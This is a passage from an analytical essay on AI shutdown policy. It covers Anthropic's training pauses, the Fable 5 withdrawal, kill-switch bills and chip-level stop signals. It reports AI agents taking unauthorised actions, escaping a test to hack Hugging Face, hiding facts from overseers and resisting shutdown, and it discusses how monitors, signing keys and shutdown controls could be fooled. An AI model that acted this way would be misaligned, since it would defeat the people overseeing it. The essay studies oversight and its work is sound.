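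Anthropic held a model back for longer. Amodei wrote on X in October that the company had kept Mythos from general release between February and June, and had probably given up "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, quotes this to make Anthropic's later delay look small. The Mythos delay is nonetheless some of the better evidence against the pessimists, who argue that a lead over competitors is the thing a company would be least willing to give up.

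### A dropped pledge and a six-week delay

In February 2026 Anthropic removed from its safety policy a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This is what one would expect from the incentive argument, since the company kept the option of pausing for when a pause would set it back least.

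Six months later Anthropic paused some of its training anyway, after Claude models had taken unauthorised actions during tests. Mills and Sabin (2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*) pointed out that the company had previously said it wouldn't need to pause if people followed its safety guardrails. Nolan (2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*) presented the pause as following OpenAI's. OpenAI's pause may have made Anthropic's easier, since a company loses less ground by stopping when its main rival has just stopped too.

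According to Anthropic, no incident prompted the next pause. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to safety-related projects, and that the delay doesn't affect the models already on sale.

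UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and held back the general release of new ones. The company started waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for the industry. UNN attributed the difference to investors' demands for quick releases.

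Tech Trenches objected that nobody can check the delay, because no outsider had seen the original November date or would see when pretraining starts. Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October before it sold shares to the public, had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" among the risks to investors. Tech Trenches accepts that the company probably did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. It adds that new versions of Fable and Mythos came out on 9 November, ten days before the shares began trading, so the products that bring in money arrived on time.

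Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report published by WPXI. For the owners in the worked example, the rise is weak evidence for the threshold near 0.2 per cent over the one near 10 per cent. It is weak because index funds had to buy the shares at that day's close, careful readers of the prospectus already knew about the delay, and postponing a training run does not reduce this year's sales.

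Amodei said he was slowing down, not stopping. He called a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he said the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The Associated Press also reports that he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress on safety by January. His decision then will be a more informative test than the first six weeks.

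### Withdrawing a model people were using

Customers lost a model they already had in only one of the seven cases. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of trusted partners. At 5.21 pm on 12 June it received a government order to deny both to all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

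The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify weaknesses in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Officials feared that hostile users would do the same. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it would comply, but it disagreed that such a narrow flaw justified "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". According to Politico, as cited by Bove, Amodei had resisted requests to pull Fable voluntarily.

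Anthropic's refusal to withdraw Fable until a government forced it to seems to fit the incentive argument, but the company's stated reason was that the danger was small. Its later tests found that every model it tried, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. If that is right, withdrawing Fable protected almost nobody, and someone who counted all of society's interests would have refused too. Anthropic ran these tests itself, though researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre agreed that Fable's safeguards were very strong. The episode therefore doesn't show what Anthropic would do about a danger it considered serious.

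Restoring the models took less than three weeks. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, counts 19 days, while others count 18 or about two weeks. The government approved Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but wrongly flags more harmless programming requests. It also promised the government earlier access to future models.

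The suspension shows that a company can withdraw a model from all its customers almost at once and survive. Five months later, Anthropic completed the largest share offering on record. But this withdrawal was relatively easy. Fable had been on sale for only three days, so hardly anyone could have built a business on it, and all of Anthropic's other models stayed available. Washington also made the decision, so customers could blame the government, and competitors could hardly present obeying a legal order as weakness.

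Anthropic faced competition again as soon as Fable returned. It had planned to remove the model from its subscription plans and charge for it by use, because computing power was short. By 18 July it had dropped that plan for its more expensive subscriptions, and Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, argued that competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had made it untenable. A company that withdrew its main model entirely, a year after launch and because of its own suspicion, would face the same competitors and have many more customers relying on the model. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to have done that in 2026.

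## What would a legally required off switch have to do?

In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny Fable 5 to foreign nationals, and the model's worldwide shutdown was a side effect of that order. Lawmakers in Washington and Sacramento now want to require an off switch outright, which they call a kill switch. Mark Nitzberg told Hall that in a factory one big switch shuts off all the machines, but for AI such a switch is "a little bit more of an aspiration than a reality".

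### Button, capability, order

Under Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, the people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. High-risk systems include programs that screen job applicants and programs that help to run a power grid. Ensuring a safe state is harder than cutting the power. If a program controls a waterworks, for example, an engineer has to decide beforehand whether the valves should stay open or close when the program stops.

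The stop button required by European law applies only to a single product. If a bank stops its credit-scoring program, the language model the program uses keeps running for the developer's other customers.

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047) would have required developers of the largest models to build the capability to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before they began training. A full shutdown meant stopping the training run and every copy that the developer controlled, including modified versions. Firms that rent out large computing clusters would have needed the same ability to shut down their customers' models, which could have helped against a stolen copy on a rented server.

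Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. According to a California Assembly analysis, he objected that the bill's approach was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. He convened a group of experts and in 2025 signed a narrower law, SB 53, which mainly requires developers to disclose their safety practices.

### The federal bill

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House on 23 July. The phrase "kill switch" appears only in the title. The rest of the bill concerns a "shutdown capability" and a graduated set of corrections. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the bill would not give any official a shutdown button or direct access to a developer's servers.

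The bill applies to a company that runs an AI system whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power, offers that system to others through an online service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read literally, the last condition would exempt a new model for months. For example, Fable 5 went on sale in June 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025. The Secretary of Homeland Security could close this gap, because the bill requires the department to update the definitions every year.

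Such a company would have to be able to stop its system from answering requests, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. It would have to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it. The department would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one of its abilities or moving the services that depend on it to a backup.

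The Secretary could issue an emergency order after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate, and the Secretary would first have to determine that one of these things had happened outside structured testing:

- the system, or someone else, sabotaged a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- the system did something unintended that killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in damage;
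- it hid an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- it pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by getting at its own weights without permission.

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, describes this as a power over systems that "can cause" catastrophic harm. Under the bill's text, something must already have gone wrong, though three of the four triggers can come before anyone is hurt.

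After an order, the company would have to preserve the weights and operating records, tell users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then have to check that it had. Investigators need the weights to find out what happened, but a company that has kept them can run the model again, and the bill has no procedure for deciding when it may do so.

A company that ignored an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day, against $2 million a day for other violations. FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026) reported that the bill would also make developers legally responsible for harm their software causes, but the text has no such provision. Even the higher fine is small for the largest developers. The rate of sales Anthropic reported in May works out to about $129 million a day, so a company that looked only at the fine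 would do better to keep selling. The deterrent would come mostly from other consequences, such as the Attorney General taking the company to court.

### Would it have applied in July?

In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, said the Hugging Face break-in was no reason for a compulsory kill switch. By most accounts, he said, the system did what it was told and found security holes along the way. The magazine also reported concerns that the bill was a knee-jerk reaction to that one incident. The draft on Lieu's website is time-stamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in and eight days before OpenAI admitted its part, so reaction to the break-in can explain the attention the bill received but not its contents.

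The draft's age may explain why the bill fits the best-known incident badly and might not cover it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the break-in began inside a test, and that OpenAI had not released the model. Lieu and Moran's bill exempts red-teaming (attacking a system to find its faults) only in a controlled environment, so a lawyer could argue that the exemption ended when the agents got out. But the bill also exempts "other structured testing", which it leaves undefined. In August, Lieu argued that the bill was urgent because advanced models were already hacking other companies without authorisation (Rep. Ted Lieu's office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026) reprints the interview).

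Even if it had applied, it would have changed little that month. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its agents might be responsible, so a report would have been due by 4 August, and by then OpenAI had stopped the model on its own. Nobody could have ordered a shutdown during the attack, because nobody at OpenAI or in government knew whose agents they were.

On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before 3 January, when new members take their seats and unfinished bills lapse. Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, has also backed a required kill switch, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. If the bill lapses, its prospects may improve in January, when Lieu joins the leadership of a Democratic House.

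### California tries again

Two years after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed an order on 18 September 2026 to form a state panel to study AI "kill switch" options. *Newsom Orders Formation of State AI Panel to Study 'Kill Switch' Options* (Ruskin, 2026) describes the order as an attempt to increase the state's oversight of AI development. Five days later, the governor's office announced the panel's four members under a headline that put "kill switch" in quotation marks. According to UA.News' *California Governor Newsom orders study of AI kill switches*, Christabel Randolph of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, noted that SB 1047 would have required safeguards before training began, while the order is concerned with ways to stop a model.

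The panel's recommendations came out on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists independent testing throughout training and use, verified protocols for shutting models down, and state authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to act. Developers would have to demonstrate that they can shut a model down, and they would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days.

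These are proposals, and legislators can't introduce bills on them until 7 December. Newsom leaves office in January, so his successor, Xavier Becerra, will probably decide what becomes of them.

The panel's proposal improves on the federal bill in one respect, because companies would have to demonstrate a shutdown rather than certify that they could perform one. The panel also wants the state to license the auditors who test the models and perhaps to assign them to companies. Rif Saurous of METR, one of the organisations that investigated the July break-in, told a state Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories they depend on for work.

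### Is "switch" the wrong word?

Eran Kahana of Stanford described a kill switch to Hall as "an ecosystem of actions" that can stop, isolate or safely degrade a system. He thinks these actions depend on a company deciding in advance how to respond, and that companies without the right policies "have no prayer". Dylan Baker called the kill switch metaphor reductive, given how many interconnected technologies are involved.

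Their objection is a fairer criticism of the slogan than of the drafts. Kahana's list of stopping, isolating and degrading is close to the graduated measures in Lieu and Moran's bill. Baker's point about interconnection is harder to answer, because the bill would act on one company at a time, while an agent's effects may be spread across the computers of a dozen other companies.

Other people accept that there should be a switch but disagree about who should hold it or whether it would be enough. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, told FOX 13 Seattle that the companies should control it, not any government. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has endorsed human-controlled kill switches, while its co-founder Bill Gates considers them "not enough" and prefers continuous automated monitoring. Jack Clark suggested in September that switches might have to be mandatory. That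 makes commercial sense as well as safety sense, because Anthropic would lose less from a rule that also binds its competitors than from a promise that binds only itself.

Kennedy's arrangement leaves the decision with the people who lose most by stopping, so they may carry on at a risk that society shouldn't accept. But a company knows its own system, and in July it was OpenAI's staff who knew which programs to end.

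### Chips that stop by default

Nitzberg proposes a regular signal to keep running rather than a kill signal. Each data-centre chip would need a message from the authorities every minute, and without it "the system does not operate". To work against a capable opponent, each message would need a digital signature and a timestamp, so that nobody could forge it or reuse an old one. The chip itself would have to check the message, in a part that software running on it could not alter.

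A shorter interval between messages allows a quicker stop but gives less protection from network outages. If a chip needs a message every minute, a copy can run for at most a minute after the authorities cut it off, but a five-minute network fault will also stop every chip it disconnects. If the chip needs one message a week, it will keep running through almost any fault, but a dangerous copy can run for up to seven more days.

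If chips shut off by default, somebody would have to decide to keep them running, so the inertia that makes operators put off a shutdown would instead favor one. But nobody can review half a million messages a year for each chip, so a computer would send them. Officials would again have to decide when to interrupt it, and could delay that decision just as easily.

A chip does not distinguish between calculations for a dangerous model and calculations for a weather forecast. If the authorities know which data centre holds the dangerous copy, they can cut off that building. If they don't, they would have to stop all the chips and restore permission site by site as inspectors cleared each one. Inspectors could then find a hidden copy without searching every computer in the world, but only if it was on chips with the mechanism. Chips that companies have already bought lack it and would keep working.

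A weaker version is already appearing for commercial reasons. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that, after a scandal over chip sales to China, Nvidia announced it would require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. Verifying a chip's location doesn't stop it from running, but it tells people where to go if they need to shut it down.

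### An older model in reserve

The federal bill would require the department to consider making companies able to move dependent services to "a backup system or an earlier version". Suppose a hospital uses a new model to sort its messages, and the developer learns that copies of the model have been helping attackers. The developer could send the hospital's requests to last year's model instead. The older model would sort somewhat worse, but the hospital would stay open. For this to work, the developer has to keep the older model ready to run, and both sides have to test the change in advance, because instructions written for one model may not suit another.

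Being able to fall back on an older model would make stopping cheaper. In the earlier example, a week's halt cost Anthropic $0.9 billion in sales and its customers $9 billion, so society gained from stopping if the chance of a $500 billion disaster was above 2 per cent. If the older model could do nine-tenths of the work, customers would lose only $0.9 billion. The combined loss would then be $1.8 billion, and the threshold would fall to about 0.4 per cent. If customers went on paying four-fifths of the usual price, Anthropic would lose $0.18 billion instead of $0.9 billion, and its own threshold for stopping would fall from 18 per cent to 3.6 per cent.

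The suspension of Fable 5 was an unplanned and fairly easy trial of something similar, since customers could turn to Anthropic's other models.

The older model may also share the fault, because developers reuse training data and methods. In that case, switching to it would not fix the problem. An older model may be easier to trick, too. A fallback from another company would be less likely to share the fault, but that company would need enough spare computing power to take on a competitor's customers overnight.

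### Newman's conditions

In the Second Thoughts post, Steve Newman listed what a shutdown plan would need before anyone should rely on it. An independent group, probably a government body, should have the authority to order a shutdown, like the range safety officer who decides when to destroy a rocket that has gone off course. The group should have unambiguous criteria, which he admitted would be difficult. Engineers should build and rehearse a quick, clean, global shutdown. Nobody should use advanced AI for critical systems, and the economy should not depend on one design.

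Lieu and Moran's bill would put the decision outside the company, but the Secretary of Homeland Security is a politician who serves the president, which falls short of Newman's isolation from outside pressure. One of the bill's criteria, ten deaths, is easy to verify but is met late. Another, an AI concealing an intention, gives an early warning, but officials and the company may argue for weeks about whether it has happened. The range safety officer doesn't have this problem because instruments show when the rocket crosses the line on the map, which happens before it hits a town.

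Rehearsing a shutdown is the cheapest condition to meet. An hour without sales would have cost Anthropic about $5 million at its May revenue rate. A full shutdown drill would also reveal unlisted copies, like the checkpoint OpenAI found ten days after its first alert. The federal bill requires no drills, and the California panel's demonstrations would be the closest equivalent.

Here is how the measures bear on the four steps that a shutdown has to get through.

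| Measure | Notice the danger | Decide to stop | Reach every copy | Keep it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14 stop function | Overseers must be able to monitor the system | Gives them the means to act | One product only | Untouched |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Untouched by the shutdown duty | Left to the developer | Copies the developer controls, and rented clusters | Untouched |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Reports within 15 days of the company learning | The Secretary can order it | The company's own service | Checks on compliance, but no rule for restarting |
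| California panel | Independent tests, reports within 48 hours | The state can order it if the company refuses | The developer must demonstrate it | Unclear |
| Permission-signal chips | Untouched | Helps only if people review the renewals | Chips that have the mechanism | Strong on those chips |
| Fallback model | Untouched | Makes stopping cheaper | Untouched | Less pressure to restart |
| Independent authority and preset criteria | Untouched, though criteria tell monitors what to look for | Main purpose | Untouched | Helps if the same body controls restarts |
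| Rehearsal | Untouched | Makes the step familiar | Finds forgotten copies | Tests whether anything restarts by itself |
| No critical dependence | Untouched | Makes stopping cheaper | Untouched | Less pressure to restart |

Noticing a problem gets the least help, although that step failed in both of OpenAI's break-ins. Gates's preference for monitoring is reasonable on this evidence, but someone must also have the power to act on the alarms. Newman thought that a plan to shut down a rogue AI would be "extremely questionable" even with all his measures in place.

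### False alarms and attackers

An alarm about a rare danger will usually be false, even if the monitor is good. Suppose a model is dangerous in one week out of 1,000, and a monitor raises the alarm in nine out of ten dangerous weeks and one in 100 safe weeks. In 1,000 weeks it will raise about 0.9 true alarms and ten false ones, so about one alarm in 12 is real. Ten such models in service would set off an alarm about every nine weeks.

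An authority that applied the 2 per cent threshold would stop the model at every alarm, and 11 out of 12 alarms would be false. Each stop would still be justified by its expected outcome, but few governments could survive a year of them. This is the best argument for graduated measures. Slowing a model or switching off its ability to run code for a day costs far less than stopping it for a week, and may give engineers enough time to learn whether the alarm is real.

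A company that received a mistaken order under the federal bill would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the department would then have five days to answer. If it didn't answer, the request would count as refused. The order would stay in force throughout, so the company could be offline for a week before a court reviewed it, which would cost Anthropic about $0.9 billion in sales. The harm to services that depend on the company could be larger. The department has to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when it writes the rules, but the bill's emergency section doesn't mention it.

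An attacker could use an off switch to cause an outage. Under the federal bill, each company would keep its own controls, so an attacker would have to break into that company or send it a convincing false order. The bill has no procedure for proving that an order is genuine, though a phone call to a known number would stop most impostors. Permission-signal chips carry a much bigger risk because one service would keep all of them running. An attacker could halt a large part of the computing industry by blocking the permission signals, and one who stole the signing key could keep a forbidden system running. Dividing the key among several organisations would make it harder to steal, but a fault at any organisation whose signature is required would then stop the chips.

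### Misuse, and who is left out

Kennedy's worry about governments has some basis in the June order, which Anthropic considered unjustified. A government could also use a shutdown order to punish a company that had criticised it. Lieu and Moran's bill would add restraints compared with what happened in June, since it lists the permitted grounds and provides for an appeal, court review and a report to Congress. But the bill doesn't make its process the government's only way to stop a model, so officials could still use the older route. The public might not learn why officials acted, because the bill exempts the information companies submit from freedom-of-information laws.

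Officials could also fail to use the power when it is needed. The order would have to come from the Homeland Security secretary, who serves a president who dismisses existential fears about AI. If California could also order a shutdown, the state might act when Washington did not, but a mistaken or spiteful shutdown would be more likely.

Thierer also warned that companies might treat the legal requirement as "a sort of false baseline of safety" and stop competing to do better. This seems a real risk if the rule requires only a capability, because a company could comply with a document and a script that nobody has run. The risk is smaller if inspectors watch the script work.

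Some developers would escape any of these rules. The federal bill exempts systems for purely personal, academic or non-commercial use. It would probably also not cover a developer that publishes its weights and runs no large paid service, or a laboratory that keeps a dangerous model entirely to itself. A company that both sells access and publishes weights could shut down its own service on the day of the order, but everyone else's copies would keep running.

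Foreign developers are the hardest case. Guthrie's reason for opposing a pause, that "China's not going to stop", applies less to a kill switch, because an American company can keep the ability to shut a model down without slowing its research. It does apply to any hope that an American switch would stop a Chinese model. The warning in Hale's title about being "steamrolled" implies that the British government, which rejected calls for a kill switch, has a similar problem with an ally.

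That is a good reason not to expect much from a British switch, but only a weak reason not to have one. British law can bind data centres in Britain and companies that sell there. A national rule that binds the developer can also affect users in other countries, as when the June order led Anthropic to cut off its British users along with everyone else.

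## Why do the exchanges so often leave out motive, copies and cost?

Judging by the eight exchanges in the table, the charge that both sides skip these points is about half right. The number of copies and what people would lose by stopping a particular system both came up in the same four exchanges. Motive got less attention. Only LeCun and Russell argued about it at length, and apart from them only the popular pieces of autumn 2026 explained why an AI would mind being switched off.

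The four exchanges that covered copies and cost were all written, in forum posts, on a book's website and in articles. The conversations held on stage or for a magazine left out the most. Eight hand-picked cases can't prove that writing makes the difference, but surveys and experiments help somewhat in choosing between the possible explanations.

### Too little time

The pace of conversation seems to explain only part of this. Ito was replying to a president's joke and had little time, but the missing points are short. "It can't do its job if it's off" gives a motive in eight words, and "Which copy?" raises the problem of copies in two. Hinton had plenty of time on Stewart's podcast and still mentioned only persuasion when asked about unplugging. Longer texts have gaps too. Thorstad found that even papers with theorems needed further premises about what the agent values.

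Lack of time may instead determine which part of an answer reaches people. *Could we switch off a dangerous AI*, from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, argues that an AI might talk its overseers out of using the switch and concludes that this undermines the objection. Only after that does it explain why an AI would behave dangerously, although it alludes earlier to survival as a goal. Someone who stopped reading at the conclusion would get the whole Cleverness reply but perhaps only a hint of the motive. We can only guess how often readers stop there.

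### What AI researchers had heard

Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in February and March 2022. Of these, 92 had submitted papers to two large machine-learning conferences. Gates's invitation was to discuss the future of the field and didn't mention AI safety, so it shouldn't have attracted mainly people with strong views on the subject. But usually fewer than 5 per cent of those invited agreed to talk.

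Gates asked what they thought of the argument that highly intelligent systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off, and that this is dangerous. The example was an AI chief executive whose plans keep failing because people shut it down, so it learns to leave awkward facts out of the one-page memo they read before approving its plans.

According to *Quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers*, 55 of the 91 people who gave some answer called the argument valid at some point, though at least 15 of those 55 also called it invalid at some point in the same conversation. The two most common reasons for rejecting it were that nobody would design an AI's objective that way, and that humans or other AI systems would keep watch. LeCun gave the first reason in 2019 and Schmidt the second in 2026. Some researchers said that people could physically stop the AI, but this reason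 was less common.

Gates often replied that a system as intelligent as a human might know about the plan and could upload itself to the internet. Other researchers expected people to see the danger and halt the work, and Gates doubted that humans are good at stopping something with so much money and power behind it. Motive, copies and cost all came up, but Gates had prepared a question about motive, and without it an hour might not have been enough to cover all three.

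For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)* (2025), Severin Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, and 111 answered. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Of these, 35 per cent agreed with an almost word-for-word version of the Unplug objection: "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly."

Field also asked about "instrumental convergence", the term for Omohundro and Bostrom's claim about shared instrumental goals. Of those surveyed, 63 per cent had never heard the term or knew it only by name. The paper's abstract gives 21 per cent as the share who had heard of it, but that is the share who knew it at least fairly well. The better people knew the term, the less they tended to believe in the off switch, with a correlation of −0.30, which accounts for about 9 per cent of the variation in their answers.

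Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from not knowing the arguments than from rejecting them. The correlation fits that, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about it. Field's own experiment counts against the suggestion, because respondents who read one of four short passages, including one by Russell, hardly changed their ratings of the same statements. Of the researchers whom Gates's team contacted five or six months later, 51 per cent reported a lasting effect on their beliefs. Self-reports are less reliable than repeated ratings, so the comparison is only weak evidence that an hour of argument changes views more than five minutes of reading.

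Many experts accept the idea that AI would have an incentive to avoid being shut down, without knowing the term for it. In Field's survey, 51 per cent agreed that sufficiently advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control on its own. The table gives average agreement on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree").

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
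|---|---|---|---|
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |

Safety researchers and academics are 1.64 points apart on whether the switch would work but only 0.36 apart on whether an AI would develop a drive to preserve itself, so on these figures motive is not their main disagreement. They might disagree about how capable the AI will be, how widely it will run or whether anyone will dare to stop it, but Field didn't ask about those. The safety researchers' averages are all consistent with a group of only seven people, most of whom came through a fellowship programme that Field also took part in, so the contrast needs checking on a larger sample. Gates and Field both collected their answers before AI agents broke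 into Hugging Face, and researchers may think differently now.

### Premises that feel too obvious to state

Field found that people who thought future AIs will be tools without goals also tended to think that humans can always turn them off and that others exaggerate the risk. A second group expected AIs to have self-preservation drives and wanted researchers to worry about catastrophe. Field linked this split to the researcher Jacob Steinhardt's distinction between an engineering approach, which starts from current systems, and a philosophical one, which starts from the limit of very advanced systems.

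The best-supported explanation for why the exchanges leave out motive is that some people think of AI as a tool and others think of it as an agent. Someone who sees a tool has no reason to discuss its motive, and someone who sees an agent may feel that its motive is too obvious to mention. The evidence is indirect, since Field measured what people believe, not what they leave out when they argue.

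Audiences can make a premise feel even more obvious to a speaker. In March 2026 Harvard University hosted an event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, with a talk, a two-sided conversation and questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that afterwards the median estimate among 89 attendees was a 70 per cent chance that advanced AI, if development continues unimpeded, will cause extinction or severe disempowerment. Of the attendees, 96 per cent thought that reducing the risk should be a priority. People who attend such an event are hardly typical, and a speaker who mostly meets them gets little practice in defending the first steps of the argument.

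### One plug, and what retellings lose

*Stuxnet, not Skynet* traces the off-switch objection to everyday experience. The computers people know are not dangerous, and newcomers to the debate notice that a computer has no arms or legs. Obama's power cord and the *New Yorker*'s plug fit this account, because both put the AI in one machine on one socket. That picture would explain why the exchanges leave out copies, but people may also choose a cord because it is funny, and nobody seems to have tested whether the picture causes the omission. An easy experiment would be to tell half of a group that a model runs as thousands of copies in several companies' data centres, then ask everyone whether people could always turn it off.

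There is better evidence that premises get lost in retelling, although it consists of a few cases. Tyson summarized the argument that converted him by saying that the AI "gets out of the box every time". If the podcast guest was Yudkowsky, and if he had his own games in mind, this summary omits a lot, including the tiny stakes, the rule that the gatekeeper had to keep talking, and Yudkowsky's warning that the results were anecdotal.

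A retelling can keep a premise if the premise is part of the story. Komando's enchanted broom, from the Mickey Mouse film, "just needs a goal", so her column includes the motive. It leaves out Wiener's other illustration, the bottle factory, which makes the duller point about noticing a problem in time and which Disney never filmed.

People also shorten their opponents' arguments. According to a commenter, Aaronson had asked for a specific scenario, but he appeared in a post beside "Just turn the computer off, bro". Critics do the same. When Field asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one respondent named the idea that AI will become conscious and try to eliminate humans "like many movies". Another named the idea that AIs can be turned off if they behave badly. Both were probably right that some people believe these things, but neither belief is the other side's strongest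 argument.

### Does the Cleverness reply persuade anyone?

Defenders may choose the Cleverness reply because it sounds decisive. They can answer any proposal by saying that the AI has already thought of it. This is a good way to end an argument, but the available experiments don't suggest it would be a good way to persuade the public.

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four polls that AI Impacts, a research group, ran with about 570 Americans in total. The group asked people how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, showed each person one of eleven arguments, and asked again. In the main poll of 500, 65 per cent gave the same answer both times, 20 per cent raised their estimate and 15 per cent lowered it. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. People rated a decoy argument, about AI contributing to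 music production, the third most compelling of the eleven, which suggests that those ratings are mostly noise.

Arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of hand, such as dangerous tools or a pace too fast to manage, raised estimates most. Arguments about new agents raised them less. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* puts one of these roughly like this: people will build systems that pursue goals, fail to make those goals compatible with human welfare, and make the systems competent enough to achieve them. That is a fairly complete statement of the AI's motive, so a defender might conclude that spelling it out doesn't make the case more persuasive.

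The first poll suggests a second reason for people who want to alarm an audience to leave out premises, which is that mentioning what could be wrong with an argument may make it less persuasive. The poll listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. AI Impacts cut the counterarguments for two later rounds, and in those rounds estimates rose overall. AI Impacts calls the project small and scrappy, and 28 people changing their minds is limited evidence.

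But if defenders were choosing their replies for effect, they would talk about cost. A company that won't give up its revenue is the kind of human process that did best in the polls. *AI risk communication for public mobilization* tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while existential risk did worst in every demographic group. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups in July and August, in which conservative and liberal men and women registered their reactions as they listened. The narrative that worked with all of them began with current problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, moved on to the OpenAI model that escaped and hacked Hugging Face, and ended with future catastrophe.

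These tests measure whether people care about a danger, not whether they accept an answer to "just unplug it". None of the eleven arguments in the AI Impacts polls was a reply to that objection. It is therefore conjecture that defenders pick the Cleverness reply because it is persuasive, and the limited evidence suggests it would be a poor choice for that purpose.

### When the short answer is fair

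The Cleverness reply can reasonably be defended as shorthand. Anyone who asks whether people could unplug a superintelligence already grants that the machine is better than people at planning, persuading and hacking. Such a system could be expected to arrange copies of itself and make itself hard to do without. A defender who says "it would have thought of that" is making both points at once.

This defence works for copies and cost, provided that the AI can affect the outside world. It doesn't work for motive, because intelligence alone doesn't give an AI a motive. A defender has to add that premise, which takes only a sentence.

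The shorthand also fails when the question is about something less than a superintelligence. Aaronson's question was about the next two models from one company, and the commenter who pointed this out asked the post's author, "Do you believe they will be vastly superhuman?" Another commenter distinguished forecasts from exploratory sketches. Such sketches are self-contained and easy to explain, but they often rest on assumptions that almost nobody expects to hold. A story that begins with a hostile superhuman AI is a sketch of this kind. It can show that a switch might fail, but not how likely that is. Thorstad specifies the circumstances in his version of the shutdown problem, because the shutdown behaviour people should want may depend on them. If both sides did the same, they would be less likely to argue past each other, as when one side is discussing a faulty chatbot and the other the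 end of the world.

### The same conversation, twice

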